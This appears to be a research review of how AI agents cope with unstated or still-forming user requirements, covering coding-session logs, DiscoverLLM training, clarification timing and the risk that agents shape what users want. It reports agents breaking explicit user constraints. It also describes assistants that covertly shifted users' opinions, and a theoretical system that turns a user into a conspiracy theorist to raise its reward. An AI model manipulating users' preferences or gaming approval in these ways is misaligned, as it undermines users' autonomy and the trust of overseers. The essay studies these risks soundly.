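The agent broke an explicit constraint in 38.33% of episodes, making this the most common kind, so a good deal of what developers say late in a session repeats what they said earlier. The agent misread what the developer meant in 26.95% of episodes, and in 44.10% of those the developer had left a consequential gap in the request. An episode could be of more than one kind.

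This study could not have found many unformed preferences. It covers only what developers asked for and what they intended. It deliberately excludes preferences because chat logs provide too little evidence about them. A developer who discovered a preference by looking at the result would appear in the data only if the discovery looked like a misunderstanding.

### Why Claude Code stops and why users interrupt it

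Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on the company's own usage data instead of published transcripts. Claude, its language model, read 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed runs and grouped the reasons for them. These were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
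| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change requirements partway through | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were due to vague requests, which a question at the outset could often fix. Far more were due to choices between approaches. Many of these choices were presumably unforeseen and came up as Claude examined the code. Elsewhere, Anthropic notes that an agent often meets things its plan did not cover, and that only the user can settle some of them. But a choice between approaches can also be purely technical, and if the user doesn't care which one is chosen, it doesn't point to a missing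 requirement.

The reasons for interruptions seem to favour the opposite view. Users interrupted about six times as often to supply context or a correction as to change requirements, which suggests that they mostly knew what they wanted and the agent didn't. But the 32% combines facts users had in mind from the beginning, facts they remembered only when they saw what the agent was doing, and corrections of plain errors.

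Interruptions are also a poor place to look for new preferences. A person who forms a preference by looking at the result usually can't do so until the run is over, and then they reply instead of interrupting.

Experienced users of Claude Code interrupted about 9% of runs, compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to a difference in supervision style, as new users tend to approve each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when they see a problem. Experienced users probably also write better requests, but they still have to correct the agent while it works.

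### Two rates for the same agent

Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. For the most complex goals, it asked questions in 16.4% of runs and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to a summary of the study by the software company Cosmic. In SWE-chat, users interrupted more often than the agent asked for clarification. Baumann and colleagues note the discrepancy between the two studies but do not explain it.

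The two studies most likely differ because they count different things. SWE-chat's example of a clarification is a use of AskUserQuestion, a tool that lets Claude present a question with a list of possible answers, according to Anthropic's developer documentation. The dataset contains 8,601 uses of this tool, or about 3.8 per 100 developer messages, close to the reported 3%. If Baumann and colleagues counted only these, they missed every question that Claude wrote as ordinary text at the end of a reply. The reasons for stopping that Anthropic lists include requests for test results, credentials and approval, which an agent can easily make in ordinary text.

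The kind of work also matters. The 16.4% applies only to the most complex goals, while the 3% is an average that includes requests to explain code or save a change. In SWE-chat, agents asked questions in 6.8% of runs when developers wanted code written or restructured, and in 2.7% when they wanted code explained or tested. The two studies also cover different users and partly different months, and agents changed considerably during 2026.

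Neither rate shows whether the agent asked at a useful moment, which takes experiments on when models ask.

### Spoken late or known late

The main weakness of all these records is that they show when a developer stated a requirement, but not when the developer first knew it. Correcting a coding agent takes one sentence, so developers have little reason to write everything down first, and late requirements would be common even if every developer began with a complete specification in mind. A separate question is whether developers would get better code by stating everything at once. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) examines this by giving agents the same requirements all together or in stages.

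Some gaps don't appear in a transcript. A developer who dislikes an assumption may edit the code by hand without mentioning the problem. In SWE-chat, a transcript becomes public only if the developer commits code, so sessions that ended with all the code thrown away may be missing. Those could include some of the worst cases, where a wrong assumption at the start made all the later work useless.

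The studies also provide less independent confirmation than their number suggests. SessionFarmer's public tasks come from SWE-chat. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* combines an early release of SWE-chat with SpecStory transcripts, and *Programming by Chat* also uses SpecStory transcripts. Apart from Anthropic's data and the 56 tasks from one company, all the evidence here comes from two collections, both from people who chose to record and publish their sessions.

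The project that develops Entire, the logging tool, can also have a large influence, since it supplies about 16% of the sessions in SWE-chat and 46 of SessionFarmer's 242 public tasks. Its developers may be unusually careful about recording their work and willing to work through conversation with an agent.

These records support the claim that late requirements are normal in substantial coding work, and they suggest that most late requirements refine a goal that stays the same. They do not show that most of the important gaps in the requirements were impossible to fill in advance, because nobody asked these developers specific questions before the first run.

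### Beyond coding

The closest large record of non-programming work comes from the same coding agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, 13% of which were for analysing data or writing documents. That share rose from about 10% in October 2025 to about 20% in April 2026.

A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made each one. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The agent made the other 30% or so of the planning decisions. Some of these were probably assumptions it didn't report, while others may have been proposals the user had seen and was happy with. The averages combine programming with all other work, and they do not show when in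 a session the user decided.

*Programming by Chat* cites Mysore and colleagues, who classified the follow-up messages people send when they write with a language model. They found that a few typical behaviours explain much of the variation between sessions. For research tasks, Wen and colleagues' small study of rewritten questions gives no comparable rate, because it included only questions that had already gone wrong.

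The coding figures may also not apply to other work because a typical run in these records is very short. The median was about 20 seconds for Claude Code in SWE-chat and about 45 seconds in Anthropic's data, so a late requirement often arrives within a minute or two of the first message, when there is little to redo. Developers can also run the code and see immediately whether it does what they want.

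The director of the charity can't run a donor report. If the agent works for an hour before showing her anything, it would have built much more on its own assumptions by the time she raises each requirement. She may also have only one or two chances to object, so counting her messages would make her look like an easy client.

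## Asking questions and showing options

If the director will reply only once or twice while the agent works, the agent has to choose carefully what to ask her. Asking "What tone would you like?" would waste a reply, because she would have to describe a report she hasn't imagined yet.

She could probably say more if the agent asked something specific, such as "Should the report say which programme overspent?", or showed her two opening paragraphs. Either message would give her a possible answer to consider, whereas an open question would leave her to invent one.

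Open questions can still help if there are enough of them. CASEbot, one of the systems that Ram and colleagues reviewed, uses a long open-ended conversation to help people turn a vague question about their health into a structured experiment on themselves. Ram and colleagues also found that systems often show people something to react to even when those people already know what they want. Asking them to confirm or correct the system's interpretation would fit better.

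### How DiscoverLLM models an undecided user

Kim and colleagues developed DiscoverLLM, a method for training language models to help people find out what they want. It describes the user with two sets:

- *I*, the intents the user can state, such as "includes an animal" for a poem.
- *R(I)*, the refinements, which are more specific intents that the user would recognise but cannot yet state, such as "includes a pet".

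A reply *engages* a refinement if it asks about it directly, suggests it, or contains a draft that satisfies it. After each reply, the user can state everything they could state before, plus every refinement the reply engaged:

Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ ∪ {v ∈ R(Iₜ) : the reply engages v}

The intents form a tree, with the vaguest at the top. A refinement becomes available only when the user has discovered the intent directly above it:

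R(Iₜ) = {v : parent(v) ∈ Iₜ, v ∉ Iₜ}

In Kim and colleagues' example, "a pet" sits below "an animal", and both "a cat" and "indoors" sit below "a pet". With a few invented details, a conversation could go like this:

| What the agent does | What the user can ask for afterwards | Intents discovered |
|---|---|---|
| Asks what kind of animal the poem should include | An animal | 0 |
| Writes a poem about a dog in a park | A pet | 1 |
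| Asks what type of pet | A pet | 0 |
| Suggests a cat by a radiator, a rabbit on a lawn or a goldfish in a pond | A cat, indoors | 2 |

The dog is the wrong animal, but the poem is more useful than the question before it. The user recognises that a dog is a pet, so they can now ask for another type of pet, though not for a cat. The second question fails for the same reason as the first.

Suggestions that are wrong but related to a hidden intent also help the user discover it. Each intent has a threshold, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and every related but wrong alternative adds 0.25 toward it. Passing the threshold moves the intent from "undiscovered" to "emerging", when the user can only hint at it, and passing it again makes the intent "discovered". For example, if the threshold for "a cat" is 0.6 and the agent suggests a dog, a rabbit and a goldfish in three separate replies, the third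 brings the total to 0.75 and the intent becomes "emerging". If the agent suggests all three at once, this takes only one reply. Kim and colleagues included this rule because people also learn what they want by seeing what they don't want.

### Training with simulated users

People can't write down intents they haven't discovered, so Kim and colleagues work backward from finished stories, news articles and drawings. A language model lists the specific features of a work, makes the list vaguer in several steps, and arranges all the versions into trees. On average, each work produces about 27 intents in five or six trees. Crowdworkers checked 314 pairs of neighbouring intents and judged that 86% concerned the same aspect of the work, and that in 85% of those the intent lower in the tree was meaningfully more specific.

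A second language model then simulates a user who would like the finished work but starts with only a few of the vaguest intents. When writing each message, the model has access only to what that user could express at that point. It also handles one tree at a time, as a person might settle the subject of a poem before its structure.

The reward for each of the agent's replies is the number of intents it brings to light, minus a penalty for length:

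reward = |Iₜ₊₁| − |Iₜ| − penalty

In most of the training, the first 250 tokens (words or pieces of words) carry no penalty, and each further token lowers the score by 0.001, up to a maximum penalty of 1. A draft of 1,000 tokens that uncovers one intent therefore scores 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, while a short question that uncovers nothing scores 0. The model is trained to imitate high-scoring replies, to prefer them over low-scoring ones, or both. One version is also trained directly to maximise the reward.

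### Results with simulated users and with people

Kim and colleagues trained two small open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. For each of three tasks (fiction, news articles and drawings written as code), they used 500 works for training and 100 others for testing. They repeated each five-turn test conversation three times.

They compared the results with the untrained models, the same models instructed to help users discover their intents, and CollabLLM. CollabLLM is an earlier version of Llama, trained by simulating how a conversation might continue after each reply and rewarding the reply based on how the conversation turns out. Its simulated users know what they want from the start but have not said it. In the terms used here, CollabLLM learned to deal with unstated requirements rather than unformed preferences.

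The main measure is a discovery score. It ignores intents that every model uncovered and intents that none did, and gives the percentage of the remainder that a model uncovered:

| Model | Fiction | Articles | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| Llama, instructed to help discovery | 37.7 | 43.6 | 40.0 |
| CollabLLM | 37.3 | 45.8 | 43.0 |
| Llama with the fullest DiscoverLLM training | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |
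| Qwen, untrained | 35.2 | 40.7 | 47.0 |
| Qwen, instructed to help discovery | 39.0 | 41.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen with the fullest DiscoverLLM training | 45.2 | 48.2 | 48.7 |

Llama did worse on all three tasks when instructed to help users discover their intents. It mainly asked clarifying questions, which the simulated users could not answer. Given the same instruction, Qwen offered concrete options and improved on fiction. CollabLLM also did worse than untrained Llama. Kim and colleagues explain this the same way, because CollabLLM's training had taught it mostly to ask questions.

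In the fiction task, the highest-scoring version of Qwen sometimes revised a single draft and sometimes offered alternatives or asked questions. Untrained Qwen nearly always produced one draft and kept revising it. After an early stage of training, it went too far the other way, offering alternatives or asking questions turn after turn. Refining one option can lead users to more specific intents that they could not have recognised earlier, just as the intent for a cat becomes available only after the intent for a pet.

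The gains were uneven, and training did not help Llama with articles, possibly because articles share conventions that the trained model varied when it should have kept them. Better discovery of intents also did not always lead to better work. At the end of each conversation, the model wrote a final version, which another language model checked against the most specific intents. After excluding intents that no model satisfied, Llama's fiction satisfied 30.0% of the remaining intents before training and 28.4% after the fullest training. Qwen's improved from 30.4% to 33.7%.

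Kim and colleagues also tested DiscoverLLM with 75 people, who each wrote a story, poem or personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen, exchanging at least eight messages with it. The interaction was rated 8 or more out of 10 by 84% of those who used the trained version, 80% of those who used the untrained version and 72% of those who used the version with the instruction. If each group had 25 people, that is 21, 20 and 18 people, so these figures alone are weak evidence about which version was better. Users of the trained version also rated their finished writing higher, took less time and were more satisfied early on.

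Their comments are perhaps more informative. Some users of the untrained version complained that it repeated itself and made only minor changes. The version with the instruction gave users ideas, but some felt it wasted time before starting. Users of the trained version praised its suggestions, and some thought it had anticipated what they wanted. Others found the options overwhelming or rather standardised, and one objected that it had removed an idea when asked to adjust it.

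### What the simulated user takes for granted

Kim and colleagues built their simulated users to be unable to answer open questions. The failure of Llama's questions therefore shows what follows from the theory, but it doesn't show that the theory is true of people. Kim and colleagues also varied the simulator by running it on two other language models, letting it consider all the trees at once and tripling the weight of near misses. DiscoverLLM led the best alternative by 6% to 9% each time, but none of these changes let the simulated users answer open questions.

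Kim and colleagues also ran a more independent test, with simulated users who do know what they want. They recreated CollabLLM's document-editing task, in which the user has a complete article in mind. DiscoverLLM's documents matched the article more closely than CollabLLM's or untrained Llama's did. Learning to offer options apparently did not make the model worse at finding out what users already have in mind. This matters because an agent can't be sure whether a user has left a preference unstated or hasn't formed one yet.

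Another assumption is that the intents already exist. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some people begin with no direction and construct their intents entirely during the conversation. The simulated user cannot do that, because every intent comes from a finished work. An agent can affect how soon the user finds the cat but cannot make them want a dog. If people often construct preferences while choosing, as the psychological experiments suggest, the model leaves out the part of the process in which the agent has the most influence.

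The update rule also only adds intents. A user who has asked for a frank report cannot withdraw the request, so the model cannot represent the director's change of mind. Kim and colleagues found such reversals in four of their 75 conversations with people, including a switch from "fantasy" to "grounded in reality". That suggests reversals are uncommon in short writing sessions, but people checked only the likely cases that a language model had picked out, so they may have missed some. The sessions also averaged only about 15 minutes, and the participants, unlike the director, did not have to consider donors.

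The study with people did not isolate the difference between asking and showing, because the three versions of Qwen differed in many ways. A cleaner test would use one model and randomly assign people to receive an open question, a question that names a possibility, or two contrasting drafts. A week later, researchers would ask them whether they still wanted what they had chosen.

### When the options decide the answer

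The main objection to showing options is that whoever selects them also influences the choice. Repeatedly offering poems about dogs to DiscoverLLM's simulated user eventually helps reveal its preference for a cat, but a real person who has read six such poems may settle for a dog.

Ram and colleagues call this *candidate steering*. The user selects from options the system generates, and a different set would have produced a different intent. This often happens when a system generates options for undecided users, so it is hard to give them the benefit of those options without also influencing what they choose.

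An option can influence a person's choice even if they don't pick it. Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026), in *The Boundaries of Automation*, give the example of the *compromise effect*, in which adding an option can make an intermediate one more attractive. If the agent shows the director a harsh paragraph, a frank one and a gentle one, the frank one is the compromise, but without the harsh one it becomes the extreme. Fourati and colleagues also note that people may change how much weight they give to cost after seeing that it hardly varies among the options. Such a change can be reasonable, but it still depends on which options they saw.

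*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that choosing changes preferences most often when the initial preference is weak or uncertain. If so, the director's unformed view of tone is easier to influence than her firm view of fiscal years. Tone is also the matter on which the agent has the best reason to show her options.

### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

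Experiments on writing assistants show how easily this influence can occur. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to one group that social media was good for society, and to the other that it was bad.

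People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that it is good, and people whose assistant criticised it were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Haste explains part of this, since the effect was largest among those who finished in under 160 seconds, but it was still clear among people who took four to six minutes. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

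The participants then answered a survey about their own views. Among those who had written alone, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The effect is fairly small, and most people's answers presumably did not depend on which assistant they had. But few noticed any bias. Even when the assistant contradicted their own view, only 30% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable.

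Jakesch and colleagues did not measure opinions before the writing task, because stating an opinion might have committed people to it. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem in two later experiments with 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both.

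In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some used an assistant that favoured the tests, some read a list of the assistant's arguments before they started, and some had neither. Using the assistant moved people's views by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with writing unaided, more than reading the list did. Views also shifted among the roughly 30% of the assistant's users who accepted none of its suggested text.

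In the second, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance, then gave them one of four topics, such as the death penalty or fracking. The views of people who used a biased assistant moved toward its position, while the control group's views did not.

These assistants were biased on purpose, and writing a paragraph of a donor report differs from arguing about the death penalty. But Jakesch and colleagues point out that a language model can also be opinionated by accident. An agent could influence the director without favouring any tone. If it writes gentle prose well and frank prose clumsily, she may compare the two paragraphs and conclude that she prefers gentleness. The draft she rejects may also affect her, if suggestions can change people's views even when they reject them.

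### Which version of a person should an agent satisfy?

If an agent can change what someone wants, "do what the person wants" no longer identifies one goal. Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system takes actions, each action changes the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores the result.

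Their version, the *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and each value of θ has its own reward function. The same action can therefore score high under one value of θ and low under another.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further exposure at +100. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time of each exposure, the second cancels out the first, and from the third onward influencing him is better than doing nothing. A system that maximises this total over more than two steps will therefore always turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he initially did not want it to.

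Relying on the initial preferences does not solve the problem. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, it will try to keep him that way. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. The system can motivate him to become one, but he hates it once he does. According to his original ambition, the system should push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

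Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards:

| Standard for judging the system | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's view at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| The person's final view | Permits any influence that leaves the person satisfied |
| The person's initial view | Can lock in early preferences or make the person unhappy later |
| The view the person would have had without the system | Gives up on improving that view, and unwanted influence remains possible |
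| The view at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave the system little to do |
| Only the immediate reaction | Ignores long-term costs and limits what the system can do |
| One view singled out as correct | Somebody has to decide which |
| Every possible view must prefer the result to inaction | Inaction may be the only thing that qualifies |

They conclude that each standard either risks unwanted influence or makes the system impractically cautious. Their examples are deliberately simple, so they prove that these failures can happen but not how often.

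The director's change from frank to gentle is a small example of this difficulty. If we judge the agent by her initial view, it should have kept the report frank, even though she had barely considered the matter. If we use her final view instead, the agent succeeds as long as she approves the report, whether good reasons or flattery persuaded her. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a common way of training language models resembles judging by the final view, because it rewards answers that people prefer after reading them.

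The last standard in the table is more promising for delegated work than for Bob. The two versions of the director prefer different reports, but both would presumably rather have a competent report than none. The standard therefore allows the agent to write either report but doesn't determine which.

Kanwal and Tran propose regulating how AI systems influence preferences over time, instead of looking for the right preferences to satisfy. Among other things, people should endorse changes in their values on reflection, and those changes should not result from manipulation. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question to whole populations. For the director, Kanwal and Tran's approach means asking whether she would still accept her new view of tone if she knew how she came to it. An agent can help her answer that question, though it can't answer it for her.

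### Contrast, order and a second look

Contrasting options help with discovery, at least for simulated users. Kim and colleagues found that even when models offered several options, these were often too similar to be useful. But models that varied the shared conventions of news articles did relatively poorly. The agent should therefore vary only what is unsettled. Its two paragraphs for the director should contain the same facts, be the same length, and be written with equal care.

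The evidence that contrast also limits influence is indirect. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' first experiment, a separate list of arguments had less effect than suggestions that appeared as people wrote. This favours showing options side by side over working them into the director's own sentences. But the list argued for only one side, so the comparison did not test contrast. No set of options is neutral, however varied, as the compromise effect illustrates. The agent could at least tell the director what it left out, or let her ask for something between the two paragraphs or beyond both.

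The order of the options also matters. Kanwal and Tran cite survey research in which question order changed people's answers, and answers to Kahneman's ticket question depended on which version people considered first. An agent can randomise the order, but this only evens out the effect across many users. The director will still read one paragraph first. If the choice is important, the agent could show her the paragraphs again later in the opposite order. If her choice changes, she probably had no strong preference between them.

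Warning people seems to be of limited use. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterward, but neither approach reduced the shift.

A warning did help in a different kind of task. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* describes an experiment in which people classified images by their mix of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice on one kind of image. In a later phase, people who knew that the AI could be wrong misclassified 15% of those images, compared with 24% of people without the warning and 6% of people who never had its advice. These participants could check the advice against the image, but the director has no comparable way to check a suggestion about tone.

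As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before he asks an AI for help, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. This may not be enough, because participants in the second experiment had stated their opinions weeks earlier and still shifted. But the early record made the shift visible. The director may have no view of tone to write down, but before she sees any paragraphs, she could note what she wants donors to understand about the bad year, then check the paragraph she prefers against that note.

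It also helps to record who suggested what. Ram and colleagues warn of *induced intents*, which the system introduces but people come to regard as their own. Few of the systems they reviewed record who contributed which part of an intent. An agent could mark "don't name the programme that overspent" as a suggestion it made and the director accepted, so that nobody later mistakes it for one of her original requirements.

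The agent could also ask the director again later. In Simon and colleagues' study, the extra conviction students gained from making a hard choice had mostly faded within a week. It is less clear whether a biased assistant's influence fades in the same way, because Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects. Waiting could also improve the agent's training. Carroll and colleagues show that a system judged only on immediate reactions will choose clickbait, because the evaluation leaves out the trust it later loses. Similarly, if an agent's reward depends only on the director approving a report, it won't reflect any regret she has about it the following week.

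Her later approval alone would not prove much, because Bob the conspiracy theorist also approves. The agent would learn more from a second look if it showed her the rejected paragraph beside the one she chose, along with her original note. If she sees only the polished version of her choice, she is likely to agree with it simply because it is finished.

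## When a late answer still helps

An agent that waits before asking the director about tone may get a better answer, because by then it will have figures and perhaps a page to show her. But it keeps working while it waits, and some of that work depends on her answer. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how fast an answer loses value during the run and how much more reliable it becomes.

### What an answer is worth

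Decision theorists use the term *value of information* for the improvement a person can expect in a decision from learning something first. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, take the idea from work of the 1960s and turn it into a procedure for agents:

1. The agent lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
2. It finds the action with the best expected result under those probabilities.
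3. For each answer the user might give to a question, it revises the probabilities and finds the best action again.
4. It averages the results from step 3, weighting each by how likely the answer is, and subtracts the result from step 2.

The difference is the value of the question. The agent asks only if that value is greater than *c*, the burden of answering on the user.

Suppose the charity's agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the director wants fiscal years. A report on the right calendar scores 1 and a report on the wrong one scores 0. If the agent goes ahead with fiscal years, its expected score is 0.7. If it asks first, its expected score is 1, so the question is worth 0.3. But if the director would still give a report on the wrong calendar 0.9, the expected score for going ahead is 0.97, and the question is worth only 0.03. The agent is equally unsure in both cases, so a rule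 based only on its confidence would treat them alike.

Dong and colleagues tested the procedure on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 comparisons. In their model, though, the agent asks all its questions before it acts, so no later answer can invalidate work it has already done.

### Commitment

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, add the work. They define *commitment* as the share of an agent's steps so far that depend on the missing information, and propose a limit on what a late answer can be worth:

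V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

V(0) is the value of an answer at the start of the run, V(t) is its value at time t, and C(t) is the commitment by then. Suppose an answer about fiscal years would have raised the chance of an acceptable report by 40 percentage points at the start. The agent has since taken 20 steps, five of which built tables by calendar year. C(t) is therefore 0.25, and the answer can now raise that chance by at most 30 points.

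The limit assumes that the agent cannot undo committed steps. This is true of an email it has sent but not of a table it can rebuild in a minute. If an agent's first two steps both depend on the goal, commitment is already 1. Taken literally, the formula then makes an answer worthless, even though the agent could start again. The formula is better read as a reason to expect answers to become less useful during a run than as an exact rule.

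Gulati and colleagues used it to predict how delay would affect the value of answers about different kinds of missing information. Answers about the goal should lose their value quickly, because almost everything an agent does depends on the goal. Answers about a particular input, such as which file to use, should lose value more slowly, because only some steps depend on that input and the agent may find the file by looking around. A late answer about a constraint could even do harm if the finished work already breaks the rule and the agent has to patch it.

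### LHAW and its deleted instructions

To test these predictions, they needed tasks with known gaps. They took them from a collection called LHAW, short for Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, made it by damaging complete instructions:

1. A language model picks out pieces of information in the instructions, such as a file name or a threshold. It scores how badly the task would go without each piece and how easily an agent could guess it.
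2. The model deletes one or two of the pieces, favouring those that are important and hard to guess.
3. Agents attempt the damaged task several times, and the results determine its class.

A gap is *outcome-critical* if every attempt fails, *divergent* if some attempts succeed but the attempts end in different states, and *benign* if the agent reliably succeeds anyway. Pu and colleagues also discard deletions that only create a different task. For example, removing the age range from a request to find users aged 18 to 34 leaves "find all users", which is still a clear request.

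In one damaged task, the agent has to use an attendance file and a list of salary rates to create a spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". The instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings has been removed. Most people could guess that instruction, but agents cannot guess the exact shade of blue required for the header cells in another task.

How a gap is classed depends on the agent as well as the gap itself. On the outcome-critical programming tasks, GPT-5.2 never succeeded without the missing information, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 45% of them. A gap that causes one model to fail may be benign for its successor.

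Pu and colleagues then let agents question a simulated user who knew the deleted text. On MCP-Atlas, a set of tasks that involve using software tools, five models succeeded on an average of 96% of tasks with full instructions, 44% with incomplete instructions, and 73% with incomplete instructions and the chance to ask questions. Asking recovered a little over half of the drop in success rate caused by the deletions.

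In a separate comparison on office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 30% of tasks when details were removed from the instructions, but on only 19% when vague wording replaced them. Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "the file" leads agents to make a confident wrong assumption, while a missing detail is easier to notice.

### The same answer at five points in a run

Gulati and colleagues used 84 of these tasks from three benchmarks, or standard test sets. Besides MCP-Atlas, they used TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software company, and SWE-Bench Pro, in which agents repair real code. Three models attempted all three benchmarks, and a fourth, DeepSeek V3.2, attempted only MCP-Atlas.

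The agents could not ask questions. The researchers sent the missing information as a casual message from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format", after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of steps the same model needed with full instructions. They also ran the agents with full instructions from the start, and with the incomplete ones and no message. Each model tried each task three times in each condition, for more than 6,000 runs in total, and a task counted as a success if at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

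These are the success rates for the most informative groups:

| Benchmark and missing information | No answer | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
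| TheAgentCompany, input | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The first row shows the clearest result. On MCP-Atlas, an answer about the goal 10% of the way through the run raised success from 0.40 to 0.78, almost as high as with full instructions. At 30%, an answer raised success only to 0.50, and from 70% onward it made no difference.

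One task asked for data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. Without clarification, the agents produced JSON, a format that programmers use. When they were told early that the user wanted CSV, they used it from the beginning. When they were told halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five steps of work. By 90% of the way through the task, all three had finished in the wrong format.

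MCP-Atlas tasks, however, take only 6 to 20 steps, so "10%" means after the first step or two, and in a six-step task the 10% and 30% messages arrive at the same point. The result is therefore close to a finding that agents should settle the goal before they start. We can't infer from it that a 500-step run has a safe period of 50 steps.

The samples are also small. The row for goals covers 18 task-model pairs, so the fall from 0.78 to 0.50 means that five fewer pairs succeeded. The starting rates also don't resemble those in ordinary work, since many of the tasks were included because agents failed without the missing information.

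Gulati and colleagues report that answers about inputs lost value more slowly than answers about goals and kept some until about halfway through the task. The difference is plausible, but their experiment supports it only weakly. On MCP-Atlas, the curve for inputs is certainly flatter, but the gain started at only 0.13 and had dropped to 0.03 by 30%. These answers had therefore lost about three quarters of their value by then, much as answers about goals had. On SWE-Bench Pro, answers about inputs lost value faster than answers about goals.

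### Where timing mattered less

On TheAgentCompany, the timing of an answer had hardly any effect. Agents scored 0.12 without an answer about the goal, and no such answer raised that score. Answers about inputs added between 0.02 and 0.06, with no clear pattern. On the tasks used to test missing constraints, agents failed every time, even with full instructions. The tasks were too hard for the models, so clarifying them helped little.

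On SWE-Bench Pro, answers about goals, constraints and inputs still helped agents 90% of the way through the run. Success was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.75 with those answers, compared with 0.46, 0.56 and 0.63 without them. These results, from Gulati and colleagues' own table, contradict the claim in their abstract that an answer of any kind past the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than no answer. On MCP-Atlas, a late answer about the goal didn't help but did no noticeable harm. The strongest evidence of harm is for inputs on MCP-Atlas, where success at 90% was 0.25 with the answer and 0.33 without it.

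A late answer may lose less of its value in coding tasks because an agent can edit its code and run the tests again. Some of these tasks also took only one step with full instructions, so all five messages arrived at the same time, which flattens the curve. The messages may also have worked as reminders. Agents that received an input at 10% succeeded every time, while agents that had it from the start succeeded 83% of the time. Gulati and colleagues attribute such reversals to chance and to a separate message being more noticeable than a line in a long request.

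Late answers can do damage in individual cases. In one office task, agents learned halfway through that a budget report should give all figures in thousands. They rescaled what they had already written and sometimes introduced rounding errors. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a test of web agents that receive new requirements partway through, describes a different kind of failure. An agent is comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user adds that the journey starts from a place called Randyland. In the failed run, the agent leaves the old starting point in the route form and reports times for the wrong journey.

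A careful person would have avoided both failures by recalculating the budget from the original figures and retyping the starting point. Part of the decline in the table may therefore come from agents handling new information badly rather than from unrecoverable work, and that part should shrink as agents improve. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), for example, describes an agent trained to accept corrections, new files and changed priorities during a run, and to keep whatever earlier work is still valid.

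### When agents choose to ask

In a second study, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each on TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The models' instructions warned that critical information might be missing and told them to use the question tool. Agents ask much less often in everyday coding, where nobody gives them such a warning.

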